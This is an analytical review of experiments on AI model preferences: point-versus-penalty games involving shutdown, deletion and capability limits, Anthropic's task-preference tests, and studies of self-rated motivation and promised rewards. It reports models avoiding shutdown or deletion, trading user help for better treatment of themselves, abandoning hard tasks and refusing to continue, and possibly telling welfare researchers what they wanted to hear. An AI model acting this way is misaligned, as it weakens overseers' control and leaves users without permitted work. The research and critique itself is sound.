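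The eight models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered 50 times at each of the 11 levels of each stimulus, for a total of 550 answers for each of the 48 pairs of model and stimulus. Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each pair's answers. The curve's slope is negative if the model picks 3 less often as the intensity rises. The slope was statistically significant for 23 pairs, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a trend that strong.

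A significant slope can come from a small or erratic change, so the researchers also sorted the combinations into four patterns. They measured the size of each change with Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the average share at levels 0 to 5 and the average share at levels 6 to 10, divided by the typical spread of the shares within those two groups.

| Pattern | Slope | Cohen's d | Shape of the change | Combinations |
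|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Significant | Above 0.8 | One direction, in small steps | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold-based | Significant | Above 0.5 | One direction, gradual or with a large jump | 4 (8.3%) |
| Weak trade-off | Significant | Above 0.2 | Any other | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | All remaining cases | | | 26 (54.2%) |

The only adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro facing capability restrictions. Three of the four threshold cases involved deletion, and the fourth was GPT-4o facing a cut in GPU power. In the deletion cases, Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when the chance of deletion was zero and switched at 10 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro switched at around 10 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not switch until 50 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no trade-off for any stimulus.

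Mikaelson and colleagues treat 5 of the 48 cases, the adaptive and threshold ones, as showing meaningful preference coherence. They say the bottom 26 show no detectable preference structure, and conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

### Why a significant slope need not be a trade-off

GPT-5's slope for capability restrictions was statistically significant, but the fitted rate at which it took the points falls only from about 96 per cent at level 0 to 77 per cent at level 10. The model still took the points most of the time at the worst level, and the calculated switch point, 16, is beyond the end of the scale. With 550 answers, even a modest decline can be statistically significant.

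GPT-4o also had significant slopes for shutdown and free time, with switch points below zero. Its fitted curves put the chance of picking 3 at only about 10 per cent when the shutdown had no length or there was no free time to gain, so it usually gave up a point in exchange for nothing. The slopes describe the small further change as the shutdown or free time got longer.

In the earlier pain game, Command R+ had a significant downward slope on the verbal scale even though it went back to accepting pain at "excruciating". The slope also depends on which responses count as giving up points. Keeling and colleagues grouped refusals and choices of option 1 with choices of option 2, the pleasure option, and on that basis Claude 3 Opus was significantly sensitive to pleasure on both scales. But it picked the pleasure option only once in 900 runs. Nearly all the rest of the effect came from refusals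 and from option 1, which offers fewer points and no pleasure.

To catch erratic switching, Mikaelson and colleagues checked whether the shares moved in one direction from level to level. They classed 22 of the 48 combinations (45.8 per cent) as unstable, including all 17 weak trade-offs. The name "weak" is therefore misleading. GPT-4o's response to capability restrictions was classed as weak because the change was uneven, even though its shares varied by 90 percentage points and its Cohen's d was 3.43, close to the 3.83 of the adaptive case.

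Some of that unevenness is probably sampling noise. If GPT-4o's true rates followed its fitted curve exactly, samples of 50 answers per level would still show at least one step in the wrong direction more often than not. A test that allowed for sampling error would count some of the weak cases as systematic, so 5 in 48 probably underestimates how often the models responded systematically.

The figure of 54.2 per cent also needs care, because in 14 of those 26 combinations the shares did not change at all between level 0 and level 10. These models were consistent. They may have given one consideration absolute priority, or the scale may not have included a penalty large enough to change their choices. The description "no detectable preference structure" fits GPT-3.5 Turbo much better, since its answers mostly varied without a trend.

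How a model is classified also depends on whether the penalty scale includes zero. Claude Opus 4.1 counts as making a threshold trade-off because it accepted a zero chance of deletion and refused every higher one. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved the same way with pain, picking 3 in the control and 2 at every level on a scale from 1 to 10, but Keeling and colleagues classed that as absolute priority for avoiding pain.

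Even in the adaptive case, it is unclear which penalty Gemini 2.5 Pro was responding to. Its choices changed smoothly with the numbers, but the prompt for capability restrictions defines its scale as running from no shutdown time to the longest shutdown imaginable, wording that apparently belongs to the shutdown prompt.

### Announcing the final round

A model might avoid deletion or lost capabilities only because these penalties would stop it from earning points later. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence saying that the current round was the last. A model that was only protecting its future points should then stop avoiding the penalties. They ran this version ten times per level on each of the six models still available.

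The models mostly did not act as if they were planning to earn future points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points barely moved for most stimuli. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more averse to shutdown (its switch point fell from 2.99 to 0.87), and GPT-4o's switch point for human oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82. Neither change makes sense as a plan for earning points later.

GPT-5's slope for capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant in the final round, which the researchers took as partial support for the strategic account. But the slope only went from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used a fifth as many answers, which is enough to explain the loss of significance.

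In this rerun, the labels for the four patterns were less repeatable than the switch points, with so few answers per level. GPT-4o's switch point for GPU power was 2.27 in the main experiment and 2.26 in the final round, but its label changed from threshold-based to weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adaptive case also became weak, though its switch point moved only from 5.15 to 6.57.

### Skipping puzzles for no points

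Models can also give up points when there is no penalty. In an informal experiment described on an internet forum, the author gave chatbots 20 very hard maths puzzles written by another language model. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing. In a second version, the model could also use up to ten "lifelines", each of which let it skip a puzzle for zero points. Guessing could earn a point and never scored worse than skipping, so a model instructed to maximise its score should try every puzzle.

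The author reports more than 40 runs across versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek. The models attempted every puzzle when they had no lifelines and typically skipped two or three when they had ten. The number skipped changed when the author offered more or fewer lifelines. Monday, a chatbot with a contrarian manner, never skipped, and neither did a base version of Llama, which lacked the further training on human feedback that turns a model into an assistant. The author doesn't give counts for each model and tested only one base model.

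The author argues that feedback training punishes wrong answers and leaves a tension, comparable to pain, that the model relieves by skipping questions. The model skips only a few because the same training rewards helpfulness. The author says this is not meant to suggest human-like emotion.

A simpler explanation is that developers train assistants to admit when they don't know something, and the models carry this habit into a game where it gains them no points. This explanation predicts most of the same results. The models skipped the puzzles they rated hardest, and they skipped more when they received the puzzles one at a time with the correct answer after each attempt, which showed them how often they were failing. Skipping also lowers their score very little here. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, skipping three loses 0.06 of a point on average.

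The author argues correctly that a fixed level of confidence cannot explain why the number of skips depends on the number of lifelines. But a model could infer from an offer of ten lifelines for 20 puzzles that the person running the game expects some skipping, and from a larger supply that they expect more. The base model is also weak evidence, because a model that has not learned to follow instructions may keep answering without acting on the offer to skip, which would look the same as a rational decision to try every puzzle.

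*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test with multiple-choice exam questions. In one setting, as in the puzzle game, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns zero. A blind guess among four options is therefore worth a quarter of a point on average, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still refused some graduate-level science questions.

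Another setting distinguishes between the two explanations. A right answer earned nothing, a wrong one lost a point and a refusal scored zero, so answering could only lower the score. If models skipped questions to escape the discomfort of being wrong, they should have refused nearly all of them, and the aim of scoring well would have led to the same choice. The models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the questions. A habit of abstaining when unsure fits this result better, since it depends on the model's confidence and very little on the points.

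The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a pure gamble among four choices, refusals in the same setting rose to between 93 and 99 per cent. They infer that the models can reason about expected value but often fail to do so while also answering a question and judging their own confidence. The results show that models can respond badly to a scoring rule even when there is no discomfort to avoid. Wu and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell where the habit comes from.

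### The problem of an instructed goal

The instructions in all these games specify what the model should value. Taken literally, the instruction to maximise points makes 3 the right answer at every level of pain, so a perfectly obedient model will look indifferent to pain, shutdown and deletion. Its answers show that it follows instructions, but not what it would do without them.

The instruction can also be read less literally. The prompt sets the goal and then introduces the penalty with the word "However". Someone who says "take the quickest road, though it's icy" probably wants the driver to think about the ice. Similarly, a model that switches to 2 may have decided that whoever wrote the prompt wants it to take the pain into account. The switch point would then be where the model stops reading the instruction literally. A developer could move that point by training the model to follow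 instructions more strictly, without changing any attitude it might have to pain.

Dropping the instruction would not solve the problem, because points have no value to the model apart from the goal, whereas a hermit crab needs a shell regardless of instructions.

Another strength of the crab experiment is that Elwood and Appel varied the quality of the shell as well as the shock, and crabs in better shells left at higher voltages. Keeling et al. and Mikaelson et al. varied only the penalty or the competing reward, and the choice was always between 3 points and 2. A model following a fixed rule, such as refusing any pain rated above 2, would switch as sharply as one that weighs pain against points. To tell them apart, an experimenter could offer 30 points for the painful option. The switch point should rise if the model is weighing the two and stay the same if it is following the rule.

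## Choosing between described tasks: Anthropic's task preferences and a small replication

The games with penalties told the model to maximise points, so its choices partly measured obedience. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, a May 2025 report on how its new Claude models behaved in testing, describes an experiment with neither that goal nor points. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4 two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Neither task offered a reward, so the experiment can't measure an indifference point, but it can show whether Claude tends to choose easier work when harder work earns nothing extra.

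Anthropic generated tasks that varied in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), expected impact (positive, neutral or negative), topic (such as science or the humanities) and type (such as recalling facts or creative writing). It also included "free choice" tasks such as "Do anything you like", and "opt out" tasks such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction".

### Ratings with a zero point

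Anthropic ran 75 rounds of comparisons and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the standard Elo system, the chosen task gains K × (1 − E) points after each choice, and the other task loses the same number. E is the chosen task's probability of winning according to the ratings before the choice, and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 32, a common value in chess, and the two tasks have equal ratings, the chosen task gains 16 points and the other loses 16. A task that leads by 400 points gains about 3 points if it is chosen and loses about 29 if it is not.

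Choices determine only the gaps between ratings, since adding 100 points to every task's rating would not change the predicted choices. Anthropic set zero at the average rating of the opt-out tasks, so a positive rating means that Claude would usually rather do the task than do nothing.

By this measure, 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks scored below zero, compared with 7.9 per cent of tasks with a positive impact. The lowest-rated tasks included designing a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants. The highest-rated included writing a short philosophical poem and a guide to building a cheap water filter. Claude preferred free choice to prescribed tasks and showed no consistent preference for any topic or type. It weakly preferred easier tasks, but Anthropic does not report the size of this effect.

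The same ratings could in principle measure a trade-off between a task's difficulty and its benefit to other people, which would count as the reward. If changing a task's impact from neutral to positive raised its rating by 60 points, and changing its difficulty from medium to hard lowered it by 20, the benefit would affect the rating three times as much as the added difficulty. Anthropic reports no such calculation.

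The zero point is not fully neutral, because a model trained to be helpful may be reluctant to do nothing. Eleos AI Research, which assessed the later Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model wrote "corporate positivity-speak" without protest when instructed to, but declined many of the same tasks when told that the user didn't care whether the work got done. A positive rating may therefore mean only that Claude assumes someone wants the task done.

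### Did Claude have to do the work?

Anthropic has some grounds for calling these preferences "revealed", because the instructions told Claude to complete the task it preferred, not just name it. But Anthropic reports only which task Claude selected. It doesn't report how long the answers were, how good they were or whether Claude finished them, so the card doesn't show how much work Claude did after choosing.

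Claude's strong aversion to choosing harmful tasks is close to a second measurement of its refusal to do them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, and a model that would refuse to design a virus has no reason to choose that task over writing a poem. Anthropic also warns that the behaviours in its welfare assessment are sensitive to training. The weak preference for easy tasks is harder to explain as refusal, because Claude could complete both the easy and the hard version of a harmless task.

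### Difficulty in later system cards

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the test on a much larger scale. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers that model, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic used 3,600 tasks, of which 3,170 came from patterns in real use, such as coding, writing and answering questions. The other 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore subjects of its own choosing. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists no task-preference test in its welfare chapter.

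Comparing every pair of tasks would have taken about 6.5 million choices. Anthropic instead ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, a chess format that matches players with similar scores. If each task met one opponent per round, that makes 90,000 choices. The format is efficient because choices between closely matched tasks are the most informative, but irrelevant features of the question also distort these choices the most.

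Another language model rated each task on seven scales. Difficulty ran from 0, for looking up a one-word answer, to 10, for research-level work. Across the 3,600 tasks, difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness predicted preferences best. More strongly preferred tasks tended to be harder, the opposite of the association in the 2025 card. This association appeared to grow with model capability, and it was largest for Mythos Preview.

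Anthropic interprets this result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. The difficulty ratings correlated at 0.83 with ratings of complexity and at 0.76 with ratings of novelty, so a preference for interesting problems could look like a preference for hard work. A follow-up experiment supports Anthropic's interpretation. Mythos Preview gave equally high ratings to inventing new languages and inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems. Reducing the language task to a simple vocabulary list made it much less appealing. The vocabulary list takes less effort, but it also lacks most of what might make the original task interesting.

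The change of sign between the two cards does not prove that Claude's preferences reversed, because Anthropic changed the tasks and the measure of difficulty as well as the model. The comparison among the four newer models is safer, since they all faced the same tasks. But a research-level problem presumably demands less of a stronger model, so if every model liked tasks slightly below the limit of its ability, the stronger ones would appear to like difficulty more.

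*Opus 4.8 Part 2* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the findings of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. The model favoured well-defined technical work over creative or introspective tasks. Unlike the models before it, it also preferred easier tasks to harder ones, although Claude Opus 4 had shown the same preference weakly a year earlier. When Mowshowitz gave Opus 4.8 the card, it described its liking for a task as peaking at a lower difficulty than other models' and then falling faster. If that is right, preference rises and then falls with difficulty, so the correlation between the two can be positive or negative depending on how many tasks lie on each side of the peak.

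Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Opus 5, which has its own *System Card* (2026) from July. Because the preference changed this much between models released only months apart, a result for one version of Claude is a poor guide to the next.

### Changing the question put to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's standard prompt told Mythos Preview that the choice of task was entirely up to it. The researchers repeated the test with five other prompts. One was a casual paraphrase that did not ask the model to do the task it chose, and another told it that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. The other three asked it to complete the task that seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful.

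Apart from the "helpful" version, the ratings from different prompts had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89, so much of the ranking stayed the same when the model was not required to do the work. The ranking by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking by preference, which suggests that the model wasn't only picking whatever would help a user most.

Harmful tasks probably raise these correlations, since a model can rank them last under almost any wording. Eleos looked at harmless tasks separately, using two earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and found much weaker agreement. The model's stated preferences were largely consistent, but they only weakly predicted which tasks it would choose to perform. It tended to state a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

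This conflicts with Anthropic's result, in which the model tended to choose harder tasks even though it had to do the work. Differences in the tasks or model versions may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, Mythos Preview's preference for hard tasks is best treated as a finding about its choices in Anthropic's test.

A model that chooses a hard task also won't necessarily persist with it. Several users inside Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had abandoned a task as too difficult and refused to continue, even after some back-and-forth. Anthropic thinks these may not be isolated incidents.

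### Helpfulness against better treatment

The Mythos Preview card also describes a test in which the model could gain something for itself. Anthropic asked the model which of two situations it would prefer. In one, Anthropic made a change to the model's treatment that Mythos Preview had suggested, such as giving it a say in its own training. In the other, Claude helped a user or refused a harmful request. The lowest level of help saved a user several hours of work, for example by reorganising some code.

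The trade is hypothetical on both sides. The model did not reorganise any code or do worse work in exchange for better treatment, and Anthropic did not promise to act on its choices. The table shows how often three of the models chose better treatment over the lowest level of helpfulness.

| Model | Neutral question | Question from the "model welfare team" | Added note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
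|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(Anthropic's text reverses the last two figures for Mythos Preview in one place. The order here matches its main result and the pattern in the other two models.)

Anthropic measured consistency by asking each question 30 times, with different wordings and both orders of the options, and counting how often an answer disagreed with the model's majority answer. Mythos Preview's answers disagreed 8 per cent of the time, but one phrase about who was asking changed its overall rate by 24 percentage points. The waiting prices in *Cash or Comfort?* showed the same pattern.

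When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult, Mythos Preview chose better treatment only 12 per cent of the time, and the rates for all models were between 8 and 20 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.8 also rarely accepted harm on the scale of ruining someone's day, doing so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the benefit went to a single instance of the model. Its two highest-ranked benefits were a say in training and a say in the deployment of later models, but these fell to ninth and twelfth when the prompt left out Anthropic. In its reasoning, the model described them as speculative in that context. Mowshowitz suggests that it may instead have been telling Anthropic's welfare researchers what they wanted to hear.

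### A replication with two answer formats

An informal replication on an internet forum used twelve tasks to test the preferences of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Ten were the examples in the Claude 4 card, five from the top of Opus 4's ranking and five from the bottom. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models only had to name the task they would work on, so these choices were hypothetical, unlike the ones in Anthropic's test.

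The author used five templates for each comparison to reduce the influence of any one wording, and collected answers in two formats. In free text, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and a second model read the reply to see which task, if any, the first had picked. In structured output, the model had to return one of the two options. The author fitted Bradley-Terry ratings and set the rating for "Do nothing" to zero.

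Every task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats. The sizes of the ratings often differed substantially, and for some tasks the two formats' confidence intervals did not overlap. A researcher would reach the same conclusion from either format about whether a model preferred a task to doing nothing, but not about how strong that preference was.

Refusals explain part of the difference. When asked in free text to choose between two harmful tasks, both models often declined, and Haiku 4.5 sometimes called the question a test. A Bradley-Terry model is fitted only to comparisons with a winner, so a refusal adds nothing to the fit, even though it is good evidence that the language model prefers doing nothing to doing either task.

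The lost comparisons are also the ones that best separate disliked tasks from each other. Suppose one harmful task is rated 4 units below a popular task and another is rated 6 units below it. The model should choose the popular task over the first 98.2 per cent of the time and over the second 99.8 per cent of the time. If each harmful task were compared with the popular one 30 times, the first would lose every comparison in 58 per cent of experiments and the second in 93 per cent. Both would therefore often lose all 30, which would reveal little about which one the model likes less. Comparing the two harmful tasks directly would show this in few trials, because the model should choose the first 88 per cent of the time. When the model refuses to make that comparison, the ratings of both tasks become very uncertain.

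Structured output produces a choice where free text produced a refusal, but a model with no preference between two atrocities must still name one, and it may choose by position or wording. The narrower confidence intervals are then partly an effect of forcing an answer. Offering "neither" or "equal" as an answer would avoid this. Free text also gave the models room to reason before choosing, which the author suggests may have changed their ratings. Because the two formats differ in both respects, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of refusal.

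### Do two tasks cost the sum of their parts?

The replication's most original test asked the model to choose between sequences of tasks, such as task A followed by task B. If each task has a stable appeal, whether positive or negative, a sequence's rating should be the sum of its tasks' ratings. For example, a task rated +2 followed by one rated −1 should have a combined rating of +1, and the model should choose that sequence over doing nothing about 73 per cent of the time.

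This property, additivity, matters for effort because it lets a researcher predict the reward a model needs for a long job from the reward it needs for a short one. The invented model from the start of this report needed 8 extra points to choose a job with 80 extra items. If additivity holds, it should need 16 extra points for 160 extra items. If not, the 8-point figure applies only to 80 extra items.

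The test needs a meaningful zero because adding 1 to every single-task rating leaves the predicted choices between single tasks unchanged but raises every two-task sum by 2. Fixing "Do nothing" at zero removes this ambiguity, provided that doing nothing is neutral for the model.

The author ran this part with structured output only. Ratings of sequences correlated clearly with the sums, but far from perfectly. GPT-5 mini rated sequences of the most disliked tasks higher than a straight-line fit predicted, and sequences of more neutral tasks lower. Plausibly, two catastrophic requests don't seem twice as bad as one, since the first is enough for a refusal.

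Haiku 4.5 departed from additivity in a way that bears more directly on effort. It rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated sequences of those same tasks below it. If the values were additive, tasks that were each better than doing nothing would also be better than it in sequence. A fixed penalty for taking on a second task could produce this pattern, because it would cancel out when Haiku compared two sequences and affect only comparisons with doing nothing. The longer wording of the sequences might have the same effect.

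The author concludes that preferences for individual tasks combine coherently, but a correlation is weak evidence for that. A model that averaged its ratings of the two tasks instead of adding them would produce a perfect correlation with the sum. If a model liked five tasks equally, disliked five equally, and judged each sequence entirely by its worse task, its ratings for all pairs of different tasks would still correlate with the sums at 0.80. To support additivity, the sequence ratings plotted against the sums must lie along a line through zero with a slope of one.

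The choice of tasks also makes agreement easier. Ten of the twelve came from the extremes of another model's ranking, so two models can agree on every sign by choosing harmless creative work and rejecting mass murder. None of the twelve was included to vary difficulty while keeping the subject the same. A better test of effort would use dull, harmless jobs, such as sorting 20 items, and compare doing one, two or four batches with doing nothing.

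## Self-reported motivation and the offer of a $1,000 reward

Comparing tasks in pairs takes many questions, and each answer shows only which of two tasks a model prefers. Asking for a rating is quicker. In a study published in March 2026, language models rated how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The same models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out every task on its own, all in separate sessions. The researchers could therefore check whether the ratings predicted what a model chose and how well it worked.

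The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Mistral 7B v0.3. They were already old when the study appeared, since OpenAI had by then released GPT-5.4 and Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Llama and Mistral models were also small for their time.

Most of the tasks were ordinary requests, such as writing a mystery story or a program to solve quadratic equations. The researchers also included 83 repetitive or exhaustive tasks, 169 that required physical action and 70 that a model should refuse on ethical or legal grounds. A task could belong to more than one category.

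### How repeatable the ratings are

The models rated repetitive tasks low. One model, asked about counting from 1 to 1 billion, explained that the work was repetitive and took too much time. Explanations of low ratings often contained words such as "tedious" and "chore", but also "physical" and "illegal", so a low rating can mean that a task is dull, or that the model can't or shouldn't do it.

When the researchers put the same question to a model twice, its two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. This test-retest reliability is high partly because the tasks vary so widely. A model can easily rate a story above a crime both times. Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. A reliability of 0.88 then implies random variation of about 7 points in each rating. Among ordinary tasks whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same random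 variation would lower the reliability to about 0.52.

The ratings agreed less when the question was changed. In one version, the model rated its interest, eagerness for the challenge, confidence, fear of doing badly and sense of the task's value, and then gave an overall motivation score. That score correlated at 0.84 with the original rating. Ratings given after the task correlated at only 0.64 with the original ones. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since the model could by then see its own answer.

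### Choosing a task and stopping before the work

For the choice experiment, the researchers drew 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told each model to choose one task and do it. The model had to give the number of its chosen task and a one-sentence reason, then write "ANSWER:" and begin. The researchers' software stopped the model at that word, so it never did the work.

This design falls between a hypothetical choice and an enacted one. A language model writes its response from left to right, so stopping it after the choice cannot affect the choice. The model's instructions were also the same as if the researchers had let it continue. But the experiment can't show whether the model would have finished the task or switched to something easier.

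On average, the task a model chose was rated 11.9 points higher than the one it rejected. The researchers also fitted logistic curves to the choices, and the slopes differed widely between models. The slopes imply that when two tasks are 10 points apart, GPT-4o mini picks the higher-rated one about 78 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 75 per cent. The figures for Gemini, Mistral and Llama are only 60, 58 and 55 per cent, so a 10-point gap is a weak predictor of their choices.

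Each model chose between the tasks in every pair twice. When its two choices disagreed, the tasks' ratings did not differ significantly, as expected if choices are less consistent between tasks with similar ratings. A rating gap of a few points or a single choice between similarly rated tasks is therefore poor evidence of a preference.

The finding about disagreements also depends on how the ratings are compared. Suppose a model picks task A over task B 80 per cent of the time. If it makes the choice twice, it will pick A then B 16 per cent of the time, and B then A just as often. If an analysis of these disagreements subtracts the rejected task's rating from the chosen one's, the differences cancel out on average, even if A's rating is far higher. To show that disagreements occur mainly when the ratings are close, the analysis has to use the absolute difference between them.

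Agreement between two choices can also be misleading. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks in each pair once and then kept that order, so a model that always picked the first task would have repeated every choice.

### What the promise of $1,000 changed

In another version of the choice experiment, the researchers added a sentence to one randomly chosen task in each pair, promising the model $1,000 for successfully completing it. They also added a promise of money to the rating question and to the tasks that models carried out. Nobody paid the models. The table compares results without and with the offer. GPT-4o judged all five models' answers, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 7.

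| Model | Motivation rating | Share choosing the rewarded task | Judged performance | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 → 92.5 | 70.7% | 5.77 → 5.48 | 512 → 461 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.1 → 88.9 | 83.7% | 5.65 → 5.56 | 504 → 501 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 → 69.1 | 88.0% | 5.28 → 5.00 | 527 → 455 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 → 85.0 | 95.1% | 5.11 → 5.01 | 452 → 440 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.4 → 84.4 | 67.9% | 5.46 → 5.37 | 761 → 830 |

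The offer raised every model's rating and made every model more likely to choose the rewarded task. Because the researchers assigned the reward at random, differences between the tasks can't explain the change in choices.

The offer affected choices most in the models whose ratings rose least. Llama's rating rose by only 1.5 points. According to its choice curve, a gain that small should raise its chance of choosing the rewarded task over an equally rated one from 50 to about 51 per cent, but Llama chose the rewarded task 88 per cent of the time. The same calculation predicts 53 per cent for Mistral, far below the actual 95, and 77 per cent for GPT-4o, fairly close to the actual 71. In Llama and Mistral, the offer must have influenced choices mostly through something other than the motivation that the ratings measure. These two models may have picked whichever task the prompt singled out.

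The experiment used only one amount of money, and the paired tasks did not differ in effort in any controlled way, so it can't give an indifference point. Offering $1, $10 and $100 for the longer of two otherwise similar tasks would show whether a model accepts more work as the reward rises, and whether Mistral responds to the amount or just to the presence of a reward.

With the offer of a $1,000 reward, judged performance fell slightly in all five models, by 0.09 to 0.28 points. Gemini's effort score, one of the seven criteria that make up judged performance, rose with the offer, and its answers were 9 per cent longer. The other four models had lower effort scores and shorter answers, though GPT-4o mini's length barely changed.

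The researchers tried ten such additions in all. The next table gives averages across the five models for some of them.

| Added to the prompt | Motivation rating | Judged performance | Judged effort | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Promise of money | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Threat of losing money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Threat of punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
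| Task called futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
| Task called meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

Calling a task futile or meaningless lowered performance and effort in every model. When one task in a pair was called futile, the models chose it 12.5 per cent of the time on average. The researchers conclude that lowering motivation reliably harms a model's work, while raising it has mixed effects.

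The figures show an even weaker link between higher ratings and better work. Eight of the ten additions to the prompt raised the average motivation rating, but none raised average performance. Of the 50 combinations of model and addition, only mentioning competition to Gemini produced a statistically significant improvement. The threat of punishment raised the average rating by 12 points but lowered performance more than calling the task meaningless did.

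Ratings and choices also sometimes moved in opposite directions. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 81.6 to 85.8 when the task was described as futile, but in the choice experiment it chose the futile task only a quarter of the time.

A model may also do less work on a "meaningless" task because it treats the word as a hint about what the user wants. Someone who says a job doesn't matter will probably accept a short answer, and answers to such prompts were about 30 per cent shorter. Promises and threats could lower performance if models commented on them in their answers and the judge marked those comments as irrelevant.

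Newer models also show no benefit from a promise of money. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a grid. The models date from February 2025 to March 2026. The models got 68.6 per cent right when promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and 68.1 per cent when told there was no bonus. When told to act as human participants, they got 68.6 per cent right with or without the promised bonus. Each task has an exact solution, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

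Belotti and colleagues go too far when they explain the result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust because its architecture fixes how much computation each query triggers. A model uses more computation when it writes more tokens, and the motivation study shows that a sentence in the prompt can change the length of an answer considerably. Belotti and colleagues' design also left little room for extra effort, because every prompt already told the model to be as accurate as possible, and any response over 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, counted as wrong. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* held the task fixed and varied the promised outcome, and it also found that promising outcomes the model preferred did not reliably improve the work.

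### Motivation or expected success

The motivation researchers base much of their case on the correlation between ratings and judged performance. Across tasks it was 0.33 to 0.41, so ratings account for about 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance. They argue that ratings, choices, effort and performance fit together well enough to treat motivation as a coherent property of the models, at least as a description of the models' behaviour.

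The ratings may instead reflect how well a model expects to do. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and some were impossible. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens, so no model could count to a billion. A model that recognised this would give the task a low rating and then receive a low score for completing it, even if motivation played no part.

Models can make such predictions to some extent. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate, before trying each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to solve it. All the models were overconfident, but most gave higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't.

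These expectations can also guide choices. Barkan and colleagues offered the models work contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. To maximise its average profit, a model should accept a contract when it estimates its chance of success at above 50 per cent. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates and some aversion to risk, but they overestimated their chances of success. In the motivation study, the $1,000 also depended on success, so a model could use its estimated chance of success to choose between tasks.

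How accurately a model predicts its own success depends on what it sees. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict which exam subjects they would do well in. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.06 when the models saw only a description of the test and 0.43 when they saw the exact questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) similarly describes a model's rating of its own skill, based on a task description, as a comparatively unreliable guide to success on tasks where it estimates probabilities without worked examples. The motivation study's rating question included the task itself, so it is closer to the version with exact questions.

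Several of the motivation researchers' analyses can't separate motivation from expected success. In the choice experiment, a model that picks the task it is more likely to complete will also tend to pick the one with the higher rating. As many as a third of the random pairs may have included a task that the model couldn't do or should have refused. The correlation between ratings and effort has the same weakness, because a refusal is short and looks like low effort whether the model lacks motivation or ability.

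The five-part version of the rating question provides more direct evidence, because it included the model's confidence that it could complete the task. Confidence correlated with overall motivation at 0.78, interest at 0.93, and value at 0.92. The motivation ratings therefore seem to reflect more than confidence. But the model gave all of these scores in a single response, so giving one high score could easily have led it to give another.

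Even with a correlation of 0.78, expected success could still explain the link with performance. If confidence correlated with performance at between 0.42 and 0.53, it could account for the whole correlation between motivation and performance. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.43, which is within that range, although they used different tasks and models. A direct test would check whether motivation still predicts performance among tasks that the model is equally confident about.

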